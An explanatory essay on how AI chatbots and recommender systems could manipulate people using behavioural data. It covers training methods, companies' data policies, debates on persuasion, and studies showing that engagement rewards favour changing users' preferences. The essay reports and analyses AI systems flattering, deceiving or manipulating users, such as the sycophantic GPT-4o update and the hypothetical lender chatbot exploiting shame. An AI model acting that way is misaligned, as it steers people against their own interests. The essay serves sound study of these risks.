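# How AI systems could exploit human psychology by learning from human behavioural data

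## What exploiting human psychology means, and what AI systems learn about people

AI systems that talk to people, or that choose what people see, learn from records of human behaviour, known as behavioural data. Chatbots such as ChatGPT learn from text that people wrote and from people's judgements of earlier answers. Recommender systems, which pick the next post or video on a platform, learn from clicks and viewing time. Companies gather this data to improve their products and, in many cases, to sell advertising. The same data also shows what worries people, what flatters them and when they give in, and a system could use these patterns to steer someone against their own interests.

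Public concern about this kind of exploitation predates chatbots. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, say it became widespread in 2016, when the Cambridge Analytica scandal began to emerge. Cambridge Analytica was a political data firm that claimed to fit advertisements to voters' personality traits, which it inferred from social media use and online quizzes. A year later, an Australian newspaper described internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt stressed, anxious or useless. Facebook said that it had never aimed advertisements at teenagers on that basis, but it did not deny that it could.

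A chatbot goes further than a targeted advertisement because it responds to each person individually, and its developer can train it on how people react. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some expect AI to become far better than any human at steering people, while others think people are hard to persuade, whether by a human or an AI. A third view is that the problem comes from companies rewarding systems for approval and engagement, however skilled the systems are at persuasion.

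### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Suppose that someone short of rent money asks a chatbot whether to take out a loan, and that the chatbot belongs to a lender.

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by giving reasons they can inspect and reject. For example, a chatbot offering a loan persuades if it states the interest rate and total cost and argues that the loan is cheaper than the user's overdraft, because the user can check the figures and decline.

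Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement through hidden aims, pressure or known weaknesses. Suppose a user has told a chatbot that they are ashamed to ask their family for help. The chatbot manipulates the user if its replies keep returning to that shame and press for a decision that night, even if every sentence in them is true.

Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief, by lying or by leaving things out. The chatbot deceives if it quotes the rate for the first three months and omits the much higher rate that follows.

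These categories overlap. Susser and colleagues treat deception as a kind of manipulation, since planting a false belief is one way of influencing someone covertly. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) does the same. Coercion is separate from the others because the person understands the situation but has only one acceptable option left, as when a lender threatens to call in an old debt unless the borrower signs for a new one. Exploiting someone's psychology therefore means manipulating them, whether or not a falsehood is involved.

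### Disputes over concealment, intent and harm

Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) sorts most proposed definitions into three families: trickery, pressure, and influence that bypasses reason.

Susser and colleagues' account is closest to the trickery family, because it defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly exploits a weakness in someone's decision-making, and the target is unaware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it. But nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss, and most people still call them manipulative. Susser and colleagues reply that such cases are usually failed attempts at concealment. That seems strained for nagging, which works by being noticed. If manipulation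 had to be hidden, the lender's chatbot's repeated calls for a decision tonight would not count either, which is a good reason to include pressure in the definition.

AI researchers have mostly kept concealment in their definitions of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues argue that it is probably a prerequisite, because a person who knows about the influence and accepts it has been persuaded, and one who knows and does not accept it has been coerced. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on the terms of Europe's ban on manipulative AI techniques, treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. This definition suits chatbots rather well, because users can see everything a chatbot writes but not the goal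 behind it, such as the lender's commission.

Intent is harder to apply to software. Carroll and colleagues begin with a weaker condition, an incentive, which exists when influencing people raises the reward a system receives in training. In their causal diagram, a system has an incentive to change some feature of a person if a path runs from the system's actions, through that feature, to its reward. For the loan chatbot, the path might run from a message to the user's shame, then to a signature, and then to the reward. A system may not use such a path, because training may have been too short or the data too limited for the system to find it.

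They hold that a system has intent only if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about consciousness or moral status. One test they consider is whether the system adapts. If the chatbot switched to false urgency when appeals to shame stopped working, with the same effect on signatures, its behaviour would look planned. Under another definition, which the computer scientist Hal Ashton modelled on criminal law, intent depends on whether the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw it and benefited from it. Foresight is hard to establish because nobody can simply read a language model's expectations off its internal numbers. But if the definition of manipulation didn't require intent at all, it would include a single manipulative reply that a system produced by chance during training.

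Harm is also hard to judge because it requires a baseline. One proposal holds that an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. But people change anyway, often for the better, as when a news feed corrects a mistaken belief. Some researchers would avoid judging harm by treating all intentional influence as manipulative. Carroll and colleagues' counterexample is software that orders mathematics exercises so that pupils learn faster. The software has an incentive to change what pupils believe, and would be useless without it. Manipulation also does not always leave people worse off. For example, changing the default on organ donor forms raises registrations, partly because departing from a default takes effort.

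It therefore makes sense to separate how an influence works from the harm it does. An experiment in which a chatbot shifts people's opinions measures influence. Whether that influence is manipulative depends on how the chatbot shifted their opinions, and whether it is harmful depends on what they would otherwise have believed or done.

### How developers make a chatbot

OpenAI, in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, divides the work into preparing data, pre-training, post-training, and improvement after release.

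Pre-training teaches a model to predict text. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave the actual next token probability p, its error is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. Whether people like the text doesn't affect the error at this stage. The training program repeatedly makes slight adjustments to the model's internal numbers to reduce the average error. Meta says it trains its own models on trillions of tokens.

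A model fresh from pre-training continues a text and does not reliably answer a question. Developers usually train it next on examples of good answers, and then turn to human judgements. Paid annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices developers build a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an output. In a common version it gives each answer a score, r, and the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

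1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. If answer A leads by one point, its chance is about 73%, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the annotators' choices as closely as possible.

The next step is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and the training program adjusts it to favour those that earn a higher score, called the reward. The chatbot generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the program makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often subtract a penalty when the chatbot drifts far from its earlier version, because the reward model's scores become unreliable on text unlike what the annotators judged. They also use rewards that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether code passes its tests, and these teach a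 system little about people.

When the reward comes from people, it measures predicted approval, and people sometimes approve of things that are bad for them. Carroll and colleagues argue that a system trained this way probably has an incentive to win annotators' approval by any available means, including manipulation. They mention as a possible sign of this that language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong. A confident tone may have led annotators to approve of wrong answers, though this explanation was a conjecture in 2023.

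### Four kinds of data about people

The text used in pre-training covers the widest range of human life. Meta lists public Facebook and Instagram posts among its sources, alongside other public and licensed material. A model can learn from text how people argue, apologise, haggle and comfort each other, and also how they manipulate. Novels contain many examples of manipulation, and Carroll and colleagues point out that developers would struggle to filter out anything so subtle. Some researchers think models also learn to infer a writer's state of mind from a passage, though others dispute this. But text rarely includes outcomes, such as who bought a product after reading a sales letter.

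Annotators' ratings record how people react to a system's answers. Google explains in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and accompanying guidance that human reviewers judge whether answers from its chatbot, Gemini, were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. These ratings teach a system what people approve of when they are judging a reply rather than relying on it. For example, a reviewer who rates advice about a loan doesn't need the money for rent and won't find out how the loan turned out.

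Interaction data record how people with something at stake respond to an AI system in ordinary use. They include chat logs and user feedback, such as a thumbs up, a further message or a return the next day. With enough of these data, a developer can see which replies people accept and which end the conversation, and can sort the results by topic or mood. But the data don't reliably show what causes these responses. If users who receive warm replies come back more often, the warmth may have drawn them back, or lonely people may be more likely both to invite warm replies and to return.

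A company can test whether a change to its product affects users' behaviour by showing one version to a random half of its users and another to the rest, then comparing what the two groups do. Because users are assigned at random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the product. This is the most direct evidence a company can have about what influences people, and outsiders see little of it. Carroll and colleagues cite research in which changes to recommender algorithms affected users' moods, beliefs and preferences. They add that outside researchers can seldom examine the systems of popular platforms, and that a company that found manipulation in its own product would have reason not to disclose it.

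### What companies' policies allow

Of these four kinds, interaction data have grown the most as chatbots have spread, and users have some control over them. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reported in September that most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default.

OpenAI states in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?*, sharing is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans, and users can turn it off for new conversations with a switch labelled "Improve the model for everyone". OpenAI does not train on temporary chats, and it trains on data from business accounts and the API only if the customer opts in.

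Google users make the choice through a setting named Keep Activity. When it is on, Google may use chats to train its models, with the help of human reviewers, and keeps reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deletes them. Google stores new chats for 72 hours and does not train on them if the setting is off. In its March 2025 notice, Google described the corresponding setting as on by default for adults.

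Until 2025, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, trained on consumer chats only if users explicitly enabled this, according to Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025). Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), existing users had to choose whether to allow training by 8 October to keep using Claude, and new users had to choose at sign-up. Anthropic keeps the chats of those who agree for five years and other chats for 30 days. The company presents this as a choice to allow training, but the privacy policy in force since July 2026, reproduced by the tracking site ConductAtlas, permits training "unless you opt out". Opting out does not cover conversations that Anthropic's systems flag for safety review. It also does not affect finished models or training already under way, as Anthropic's *How do I change my model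 improvement privacy setting?* explains.

At all three companies, rating a reply can let the company use chats even if the user has opted out of training. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Google collects up to the last 24 hours of chats along with the feedback. Anthropic stores the whole related conversation and removes the link to the user's identity. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may use the conversation to study user behaviour and train models. Rated conversations are especially useful for training a reward model because each one pairs a reply with a real user's rating of it.

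Meta trains on people's exchanges with its AI features as well as on public posts. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) announced that both practices would extend to the European Union, where people would have a right to object to the use of their public data. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that Meta offered no opt-out from training outside Brazil and Europe, although users could delete their chatbot conversations to keep them out of future training.

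## The view that AI will gain a decisive advantage from its experience of people

A company with a popular chatbot can collect more conversations in a few minutes than one person has in a lifetime. On the advantage view, this experience, combined with training that favours whatever works, will let AI steer people far better than any human can. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted something like this in a post on 25 October 2023, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces. He expected AI to become better than any human at persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and thought this might have very strange results. He gave no reasons in the post, but other people have tried to supply them.

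### Why persuasion might suit machine learning

Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) that persuasion is a relatively easy skill to train. Reinforcement learning works best when a system can make many attempts and get a score soon after each one. A conversation lasts minutes, and a developer can ask people straight afterwards what they now think, whereas a plan for running a company may take months to succeed or fail. Barnes estimated that, at $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 5 million hours of this feedback, or 30 million ten-minute conversations.

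Her other argument is that AI could gain influence through the amount of time it spends with people. Political canvassing seems to change very few votes, but a canvasser gets only a few minutes with each voter. A partner or close friend gets years, and probably has much more influence, although good data on this are hard to find. An AI no more persuasive than a charismatic, opinionated spouse could therefore have a very large effect if millions of people spent their evenings talking to it. Its effect on their views could be temporary, as long as they trusted it above other sources and came back before the effect wore off.

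A user called trevor on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, puts more weight on trial and error. In *AI Safety is Dropping the Ball on Clown Attacks* (2023), trevor argues that social media platforms can discover ways to influence people without any theory of psychology, because they have "the ability to just try tons of things and see what works". A platform can show different combinations of posts to different users and keep whichever ones move people in the desired direction, as long as it can measure the effect. It can also use the results to predict how similar people will react. The method trevor has in mind is called a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine. The algorithm spreads users across several options and gradually sends more of them to the one doing best, while still occasionally trying the others.

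trevor also makes a much bolder claim, with more than 70% confidence: that governments or intelligence agencies already use "clown attacks", in which they discredit an idea by having low-status people voice it. The evidence for this is thin. trevor mostly infers it from the existence of the data and the algorithms, and says the burden of proof should fall on anyone who thinks our minds are safe. In a second post, trevor (2023), in *We are already in a persuasion-transformed world and must take precautions*, adds that this kind of research needs huge numbers of unsuspecting users. If secrecy explains why nobody has seen the evidence, outsiders can't check the claim. But the argument about trial and error doesn't depend on any secret programme.

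Louis Rosenberg, chief scientist at Unanimous AI, is more worried about what happens within a single conversation. *The Manipulation Problem* (Rosenberg, 2023) describes a loop in which a system tries to influence someone, senses the reaction, adjusts its tactics and tries again. He compares this to a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature and adjusts the heat until the room reaches the chosen setting. Here the person takes the place of the room, and the setting is whatever a sponsor wants that person to do. He writes that social media campaigns are like buckshot, while conversational agents could be more like "heat seeking missiles".

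Rosenberg acknowledges the objection that human salespeople already do this. He replies that AI could read facial movements too slight for a person to see, and that platforms would store which approaches worked on each user, such as facts, emotional appeals or playing on insecurities. A text chat shows no faces, so the stored record matters more for today's chatbots. He also cites DeepNash, a DeepMind program that learned to bluff human players in the board game Stratego, as a sign that AI can be strategic. This is weaker evidence, because Stratego has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise against copies of itself. To practise persuasion the same way, it would need a realistic imitation of a person.

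### How a system's experience differs from a person's

*AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) lists seven asymmetries between a person and a conversational agent. Two, superior intelligence and people's tendency to defer to experts, have little to do with experience of people. The others come closer to supporting the view that this experience will give AI a decisive advantage, though not all of them depend on scale.

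The number of encounters is the easiest part to calculate. Someone who has 20 conversations a day for 60 years has 438,000. If a billion people each had one conversation a day with the same chatbot, it would handle about 11,600 every second, reaching 438,000 in about 38 seconds and Barnes's 30 million in about 43 minutes.

These figures are a little generous. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported more than a billion weekly users in August, and not all of them use ChatGPT every day. But even if each user had only one conversation a week, a lifetime's worth would accumulate in about four and a half minutes. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also found that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

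Memory adds to this difference. People forget most of what others tell them and can't look up strangers' private conversations, while a company can keep chats for years and compare them. Rosenberg points out that a platform could track one person's reactions across many encounters while appearing each time under a new name and face. The person would think they were meeting someone new each time, so they would learn nothing about the system from one encounter to the next.

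Software is also fast and doesn't get tired. It can immediately answer an objection with more facts than the listener could check, and its hundredth attempt can be as polite as its first. A chatbot can spend another hour on a reluctant customer for very little money, whereas a salesperson has to decide whether the customer is worth the time.

An AI's aims may also be hidden. Lachman (2026), in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, observes that people know a used car salesman wants to make a profit, and they can walk away. A chatbot's sales pitch may be invisible and may sound like a trusted friend talking. In a January 2026 essay, Rosenberg worries that a sponsor could pay to steer an assistant that is useful the rest of the time, leaving the user unable to tell when it is helping and when it is influencing them.

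Personal knowledge is also one-sided. A user may tell a chatbot about their debts, marriage and health, but the chatbot has no comparable life for the user to learn about. If it has an age, an accent or a friendly face, a designer chose them. It is hard for the user to infer anything about the chatbot from these traits or from any feelings it expresses.

Con artists have always hidden their aims and learned more about their victims than they revealed about themselves. An AI system could do the same, but it could also learn from a record of millions of other conversations and run experiments in millions more, which no con artist has been able to do.

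### Finding out what works by testing millions of people

Suppose that half of users normally accept a chatbot's suggestion, and that a company wants to know whether a new wording changes this. It runs an A/B test, comparing the two wordings on two random groups of users. The two groups will differ slightly by chance, so the company needs large groups to detect a small effect. The number of people it needs in each group is roughly

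n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the usual acceptance rate, here 0.5, and d is the smallest change the company wants to detect. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% if the wording makes no difference. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real change of size d. Because d is squared, detecting a change one-tenth as large takes a hundred times as many people.

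| Change in acceptance rate | People in each group | Both groups together, in lifetimes of 438,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | about 1,600 | less than 0.01 |
| 1 percentage point | about 40,000 | about 0.2 |
| 0.1 percentage points | about 4 million | about 18 |

Someone who turned every conversation of their life into an experiment could therefore complete about five tests precise enough to detect a one-point change, but none precise enough to detect a change of a tenth of a point. For a company with a billion users, a group of 4 million is only 0.4% of the total. The company could run about 12,500 one-point tests at the same time without putting any user in two of them. Even if none of the changes had any effect, about 625 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so the company would have to repeat the promising tests to find out which results were real.

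OpenAI's 2025 tests of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, are an example of what such testing can find. According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, OpenAI compared versions of a planned April update, and one labelled "HH" did best because users came back more often. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone had warned against it. The update turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later wrote that A/B tests had seemed to show that the small number of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI could use the tests to find a version that brought people back without knowing why it worked, but the tests didn't show whether that version was good for people.

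But a large sample makes small effects easier to detect without making them bigger. A change of a tenth of a percentage point means one person in a thousand decides differently. Across a billion users that is a million people, which would matter a lot to an advertiser or a political campaign, but it is far from control over any individual. Detecting a large effect doesn't take a billion users. If a simple phrase changed most people's decisions, a university could show it with a few hundred volunteers, and advertisers would probably have found it long ago.

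The advantage view therefore depends on effects that small studies would miss. A company might combine many small improvements, or find tactics that work only over months of conversation or only on certain kinds of people. The combined influence could be large, but it could also be rather small, because improvements that work separately often overlap. Sample size alone can't show which is more likely.

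### From more experience to more influence

The comparison between 60 years and 38 seconds also measures how fast a company collects conversations, not how fast a model learns from them. A model's internal numbers normally stay fixed between updates. A chatbot may save notes about a user and draw on them later, but those notes don't teach the model about anyone else. OpenAI, for example, used its update of 25 April 2025 to give more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings through an additional reward signal, according to its explanation quoted in Willison (2025). What a model learns about people therefore depends on which records its developer selects and what the developer rewards. These steps slow the learning, though the delay may not matter much over several years.

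Most chat logs also don't show what happened afterwards. If someone asks a lender's chatbot about a loan, the log may end with the user saying thank you, without showing whether they signed the agreement or regretted it. Barnes recognised a similar problem with paid feedback, since what people say just after a conversation may not reflect what they believe, let alone what they will do a month later. A developer can send follow-up surveys, but responses are harder to collect in large numbers.

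Advertising is starting to fill this gap. OpenAI said in August that most ChatGPT campaigns now bid for clicks or for specific outcomes, and that many advertisers use its Pixel and Conversions API, which report what people do after seeing an ad, such as whether they buy the product. The system also uses the current conversation to choose ads. This is close to Rosenberg's loop, except that it adjusts the ads people see rather than the chatbot's replies. OpenAI says that it labels ads clearly, keeps them separate from answers and does not let advertising influence those answers. It also plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT. The separation between ads and answers matters because a company that trained its chatbot's replies on purchases would have built most of what Rosenberg describes.

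Even with good records of outcomes, a company can't learn what influences people just by observing them. In research on ChatGPT and users' wellbeing, OpenAI found that people who used chatbots for longer each day tended to have worse outcomes, but it described the correlations as "not causal". With another billion chats, OpenAI could measure the correlation more precisely without being able to tell whether heavy use makes people unhappy or unhappy people use chatbots more. Experiments can establish causes, but only for changes that a company has tried and effects that it has measured. A company therefore reliably knows much less about what influences people than the size of its archive of conversations suggests.

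Barnes herself thought powerful persuasion was possible but unlikely to come early. She gave a 15% chance that about $100 million of dedicated work could produce "highly competent" persuasion at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. By this she meant that about half of people would come away trusting the AI more than their other sources for at least the next few days, despite knowing it might be lying to them. She gave 30% each to two milder possibilities, a companion with the influence of a charismatic partner and an assistant whose advice people prefer to their friends'. She described these as "very made-up numbers".

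One of her reasons for doubt was that our ancestors would have benefited from resisting manipulation, so there shouldn't be many easy ways left to manipulate us. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, have since found that AI can beat skilled human persuaders. This is a much lower bar than Barnes's, because if experts change minds only slightly, a system can be better than all of them and still not change minds very much.

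### What people have that the system lacks

People know their own lives much better than any chatbot does. Someone considering a loan may remember how their last one ended, or know that their hours at work are about to be cut. The chatbot has whatever they typed, any other data the company holds, and patterns from people who seem similar. Those patterns may predict what convinces most borrowers but not what convinces this one.

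People also have other advisers. A sister, a debt charity or a competing chatbot can point out a cost that the lender's chatbot left out, without the lender's chatbot there to reply. People can close the app too, which discourages crude pressure but protects them less against a system that keeps them comfortable. As trevor notes, platforms can easily measure how many users quit, so they can train a system to reduce that number.

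These protections weaken as people come to rely on a single system. In Barnes's assistant scenario, the AI is so useful that people let it summarise the news and filter most of what they read, and they eventually find it hard to switch to another product. Other advisers then reach them mainly through the assistant. Rosenberg expects many people to defer to AI once they believe it is smarter than they are. If so, how much people trust one system may matter more than how many conversations it has learned from.

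Altman has come to worry that a version of this could happen without anyone intending it. In a late 2025 interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he imagined the whole world talking to one model that keeps learning from people until "it just subtly convinces you of something". The interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, was less concerned and said that, as a professor, he finds people pretty hard to persuade.

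## Two rival views: people are hard to move, and the reward is the real danger

Many researchers who study political campaigns and advertising share Cowen's impression. On this resistance view, better persuaders will have little effect outside experiments. On the incentive view, the danger comes from rewarding systems for approval and engagement, because a system can earn these by changing people as well as by serving them.

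### Why people are hard to fool

Much of the psychology behind the resistance view comes from the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier. People learn most of what they know from others, who are sometimes mistaken or lying. If listeners lost more than they gained by believing others, they would have stopped listening long ago. Mercier, Dan Sperber and their co-authors therefore proposed in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation.

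Some of these mechanisms check whether the message fits what the listener already believes and whether good arguments support it. Others check whether the speaker knows much about the subject, has the listener's interests at heart, and can be held to account afterwards. Someone who hears about a loan from a lender's chatbot can ask whether the rate sounds too good and what the lender gets out of it. Mercier thinks people make more mistakes by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information.

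Research on news supports him on this. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study media and misinformation, cite a meta-analysis by Pfänder and Altay with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. Participants were good at spotting false news, and were more inclined to doubt true stories than to believe false ones. Simon and Altay add that people who read misinformation have often gone looking for it. For example, people who already dislike vaccines are much more likely to visit websites that criticise them.

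### What campaigns and advertisements achieve

If people were easy to move, well-funded political campaigns should be able to do it. More than $15 billion went into the 2024 US election cycle. Researchers can measure a campaign's effect with the same kind of randomised comparison that companies run on their users. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments and found an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. They then ran nine experiments of their own, which increased the statistical evidence on personal contact about tenfold, and the average was again zero. Some voters may still have changed their minds, because a campaign can win over some people and annoy others, and these effects can cancel out in the average.

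Seeing more political ads doesn't seem to move people much. In a study Simon and Altay cite, Aggarwal and colleagues showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months. The ads had only small effects on who turned out to vote. Allcott and colleagues removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 US election. They found no effect on turnout, political knowledge or how much people liked the candidates.

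Commercial advertising works only slightly better. A meta-analysis of 751 estimates of its short-term effect found that spending 10% more on advertising raised sales by about 1.2% on average. The median estimate was 0.5%.

Barnes compared AI to a charismatic spouse to address findings like these, since a spouse has years rather than minutes to persuade someone. Simon and Altay reply that there is little evidence that people change their politics to match their partner's. Couples mostly agree from the start, and when their views do converge, the cause may be shared circumstances, such as children, a house or a similar income, rather than persuasion. This is a good answer for politics, but a spouse may have far more influence over what someone eats, buys or does about a worrying symptom, and people ask chatbots about all of these.

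### Getting people's attention

In September, Simon (2026) updated the argument to account for stronger models in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. He accepts that AI is persuasive in experiments, and admits that five years ago he would have doubted Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that a chatbot could raise more money than experienced campaigners. But he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He argues that getting someone's attention is harder, and changing a view they already hold is harder still.

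Most experiments don't test whether a chatbot can get people's attention, because researchers pay participants to talk to it. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* describes a large British study of AI persuasion whose researchers recognised this problem. They thought that long conversations full of information were the most persuasive, but might also be the hardest to arrange in the real world. They also expected psychological limits on how far anyone can be persuaded.

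Campaigns also have to pay to reach people. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including that expense, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The AI's words cost almost nothing to generate, but the campaign saves only about a quarter to a half of the traditional cost.

This argument applies better to a political campaign than to a company that runs a popular chatbot. The campaign has to interrupt people, whereas people open ChatGPT because they want something from it. Simon and Altay pointed out in 2025 that no AI company had said it would let political parties deliver targeted messages through its chatbot, and that users would probably dislike such messages. They could not rule out a company steering users for its own purposes. They expected people to notice all but the subtlest attempts, but a company trying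 to manipulate its users would have good reason to be subtle.

Simon and Altay's review of the 2023 and 2024 elections found little sign of the disruption that many people had predicted. In India, fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages contained AI-generated material, and Meta reported that AI accounted for less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms during the 2024 elections. Simon and Altay concluded that the evidence ruled out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtler ones. Most of this evidence concerned fake images, recordings and posts. It is weak evidence about persuasion in conversation, because only 7% of people in a survey that Simon and Altay cite used generative AI for political news.

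### Fraud and close elections

Deception still works sometimes. Mercier once gave twenty euros to a stranger who claimed to be a doctor without his wallet. The man seemed accountable because he handed over a business card with a number to call for repayment. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* agrees that people are less gullible than their reputation suggests, but disputes his conclusion that deception is therefore rare and usually fails.

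The reviewer has a point, because a fraudster doesn't need to fool most people. If a scam works on one person in 10,000, contacting a million people produces a hundred victims. Human fraudsters have to spend time on many people who will never pay, but AI can do that work for very little money. Fraud could therefore become much more common even if the resistance view is right about the average person.

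Small effects can also decide a close election, and campaigns can make them larger. Kalla and Broockman describe how Working America, a canvassing organisation, ran experiments early in a campaign to find persuadable groups of voters. Those groups stayed persuadable until Election Day. In one state, using these results to choose whom to visit produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than relying on polls, experience and intuition. At that rate, 100,000 conversations would produce 5,600 more votes.

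Working America succeeded through the kind of trial and error that trevor thinks platforms can do on a huge scale. The zero averages for typical campaigns therefore don't rule out larger effects from better experiments.

### Why a reward can favour changing people

The incentive view starts from how training works rather than from how persuadable people are. Suppose a news app recommends one article a day, and its recommender system gets a point for each click. The reader clicks on 50% of local news stories but only 20% of angry political ones. After three days of angry stories, however, the reader would develop a taste for them and click on 80%.

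Over ten days, local news would earn 5 points on average. The angry stories would earn 0.6 points in the first three days and 5.6 in the next seven, or 6.2 in total. A system that maximises today's clicks would never start showing the angry stories, because local news does better on the first day, but a system that maximises clicks over ten days would show them. It wouldn't need to understand anger or be instructed to change the reader.

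The general argument is easier to see in symbols. Let u₁ be the user's state on the first day, meaning their tastes, mood and beliefs, and let x₁ be what the system shows them. The reward that day is r(u₁, x₁). What the system shows also affects the user's state on the second day, u₂. Training over several days tries to maximise

r(u₁, x₁) + r(u₂, x₂) + r(u₃, x₃) + …

The choice of x₁ affects the first reward directly and the later rewards by changing the user. A system can therefore raise the sum of rewards by showing people what they like now or by making them easier to please. Reward gained either way counts equally, because the sum has no term for whether the user would have wanted to change.

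A developer could try to avoid this by rewarding only the immediate response, which researchers call a myopic approach. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that this is less reliable than it sounds. They use the term auto-induced distributional shift for cases where an algorithm changes the data it will later receive. For instance, a recommender that has to predict clicks can learn to predict better or make its users more predictable.

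Such a shift isn't always bad. A collision alarm, for example, changes its own future data by preventing crashes. Krueger and colleagues consider it cheating when a system changes its users but its designers wanted it to understand them. A system can have an incentive to change users without acting on it. They call this incentive hidden if training gives the system no way to learn that changing users would improve its score. A small change to the training method can reveal the incentive, even if the scoring method stays the same.

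One of their tests was a simple game in which cooperating lost the learner half a point immediately and gained it one point in the next round. The researchers set the learner to maximise only its score in the current round, so it should never have cooperated. With a standard training method, it almost never did. They then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate. Copies that had cooperated earlier were receiving the extra points when the selection took place, so they tended to survive.

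A company does something similar when it tests several versions of a chatbot for a few weeks and keeps the one that brings the most users back. Even if it trained each version only on single replies, it is selecting for effects that build up over time. OpenAI's preference for the "HH" version of GPT-4o in 2025 fits this description, although users may have come back simply because they liked it.

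### Experiments with simulated users

Krueger and colleagues also built a small simulation of a news recommender. Seeing an article made users more interested in similar ones, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Population-based training produced more accurate predictions, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The extra changes appeared only once the recommender's accuracy passed 60%, which suggests that a system must be fairly accurate before it can exploit its influence on users.

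The researchers had built these shifts into the simulation, so it couldn't show how common they are on real platforms. It did show that a better training method could make them worse. A remedy that rotated learners between different groups of users worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose preferences could gradually change. Some preferences made users' choices more predictable, which let a recommender get more engagement. The researchers compared a myopic recommender with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a longer period. They also scored the items users chose against the preferences users had at the start and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

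| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one by drawing users towards one region of taste. Users ended up choosing things that had almost no value by their original preferences, yet this system would have looked like the best of the three on engagement alone. The myopic recommender moved users in the same direction, though less strongly, so a shorter horizon reduced the problem without removing it.

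Penalising shifts worked much better, and engagement was only about 8% lower than with the myopic system. But the penalty applies to any unfamiliar change, including ones people might welcome, such as developing a taste for difficult music. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a system shouldn't try to keep people's preferences fixed.

They also chose a set-up in which the long-term recommender would act on its incentive, and they say not every real setting will be like this. Real people's preferences depend on much more than what a feed shows them. So both papers show that ordinary rewards can favour changing users, but neither measures how often this happens. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

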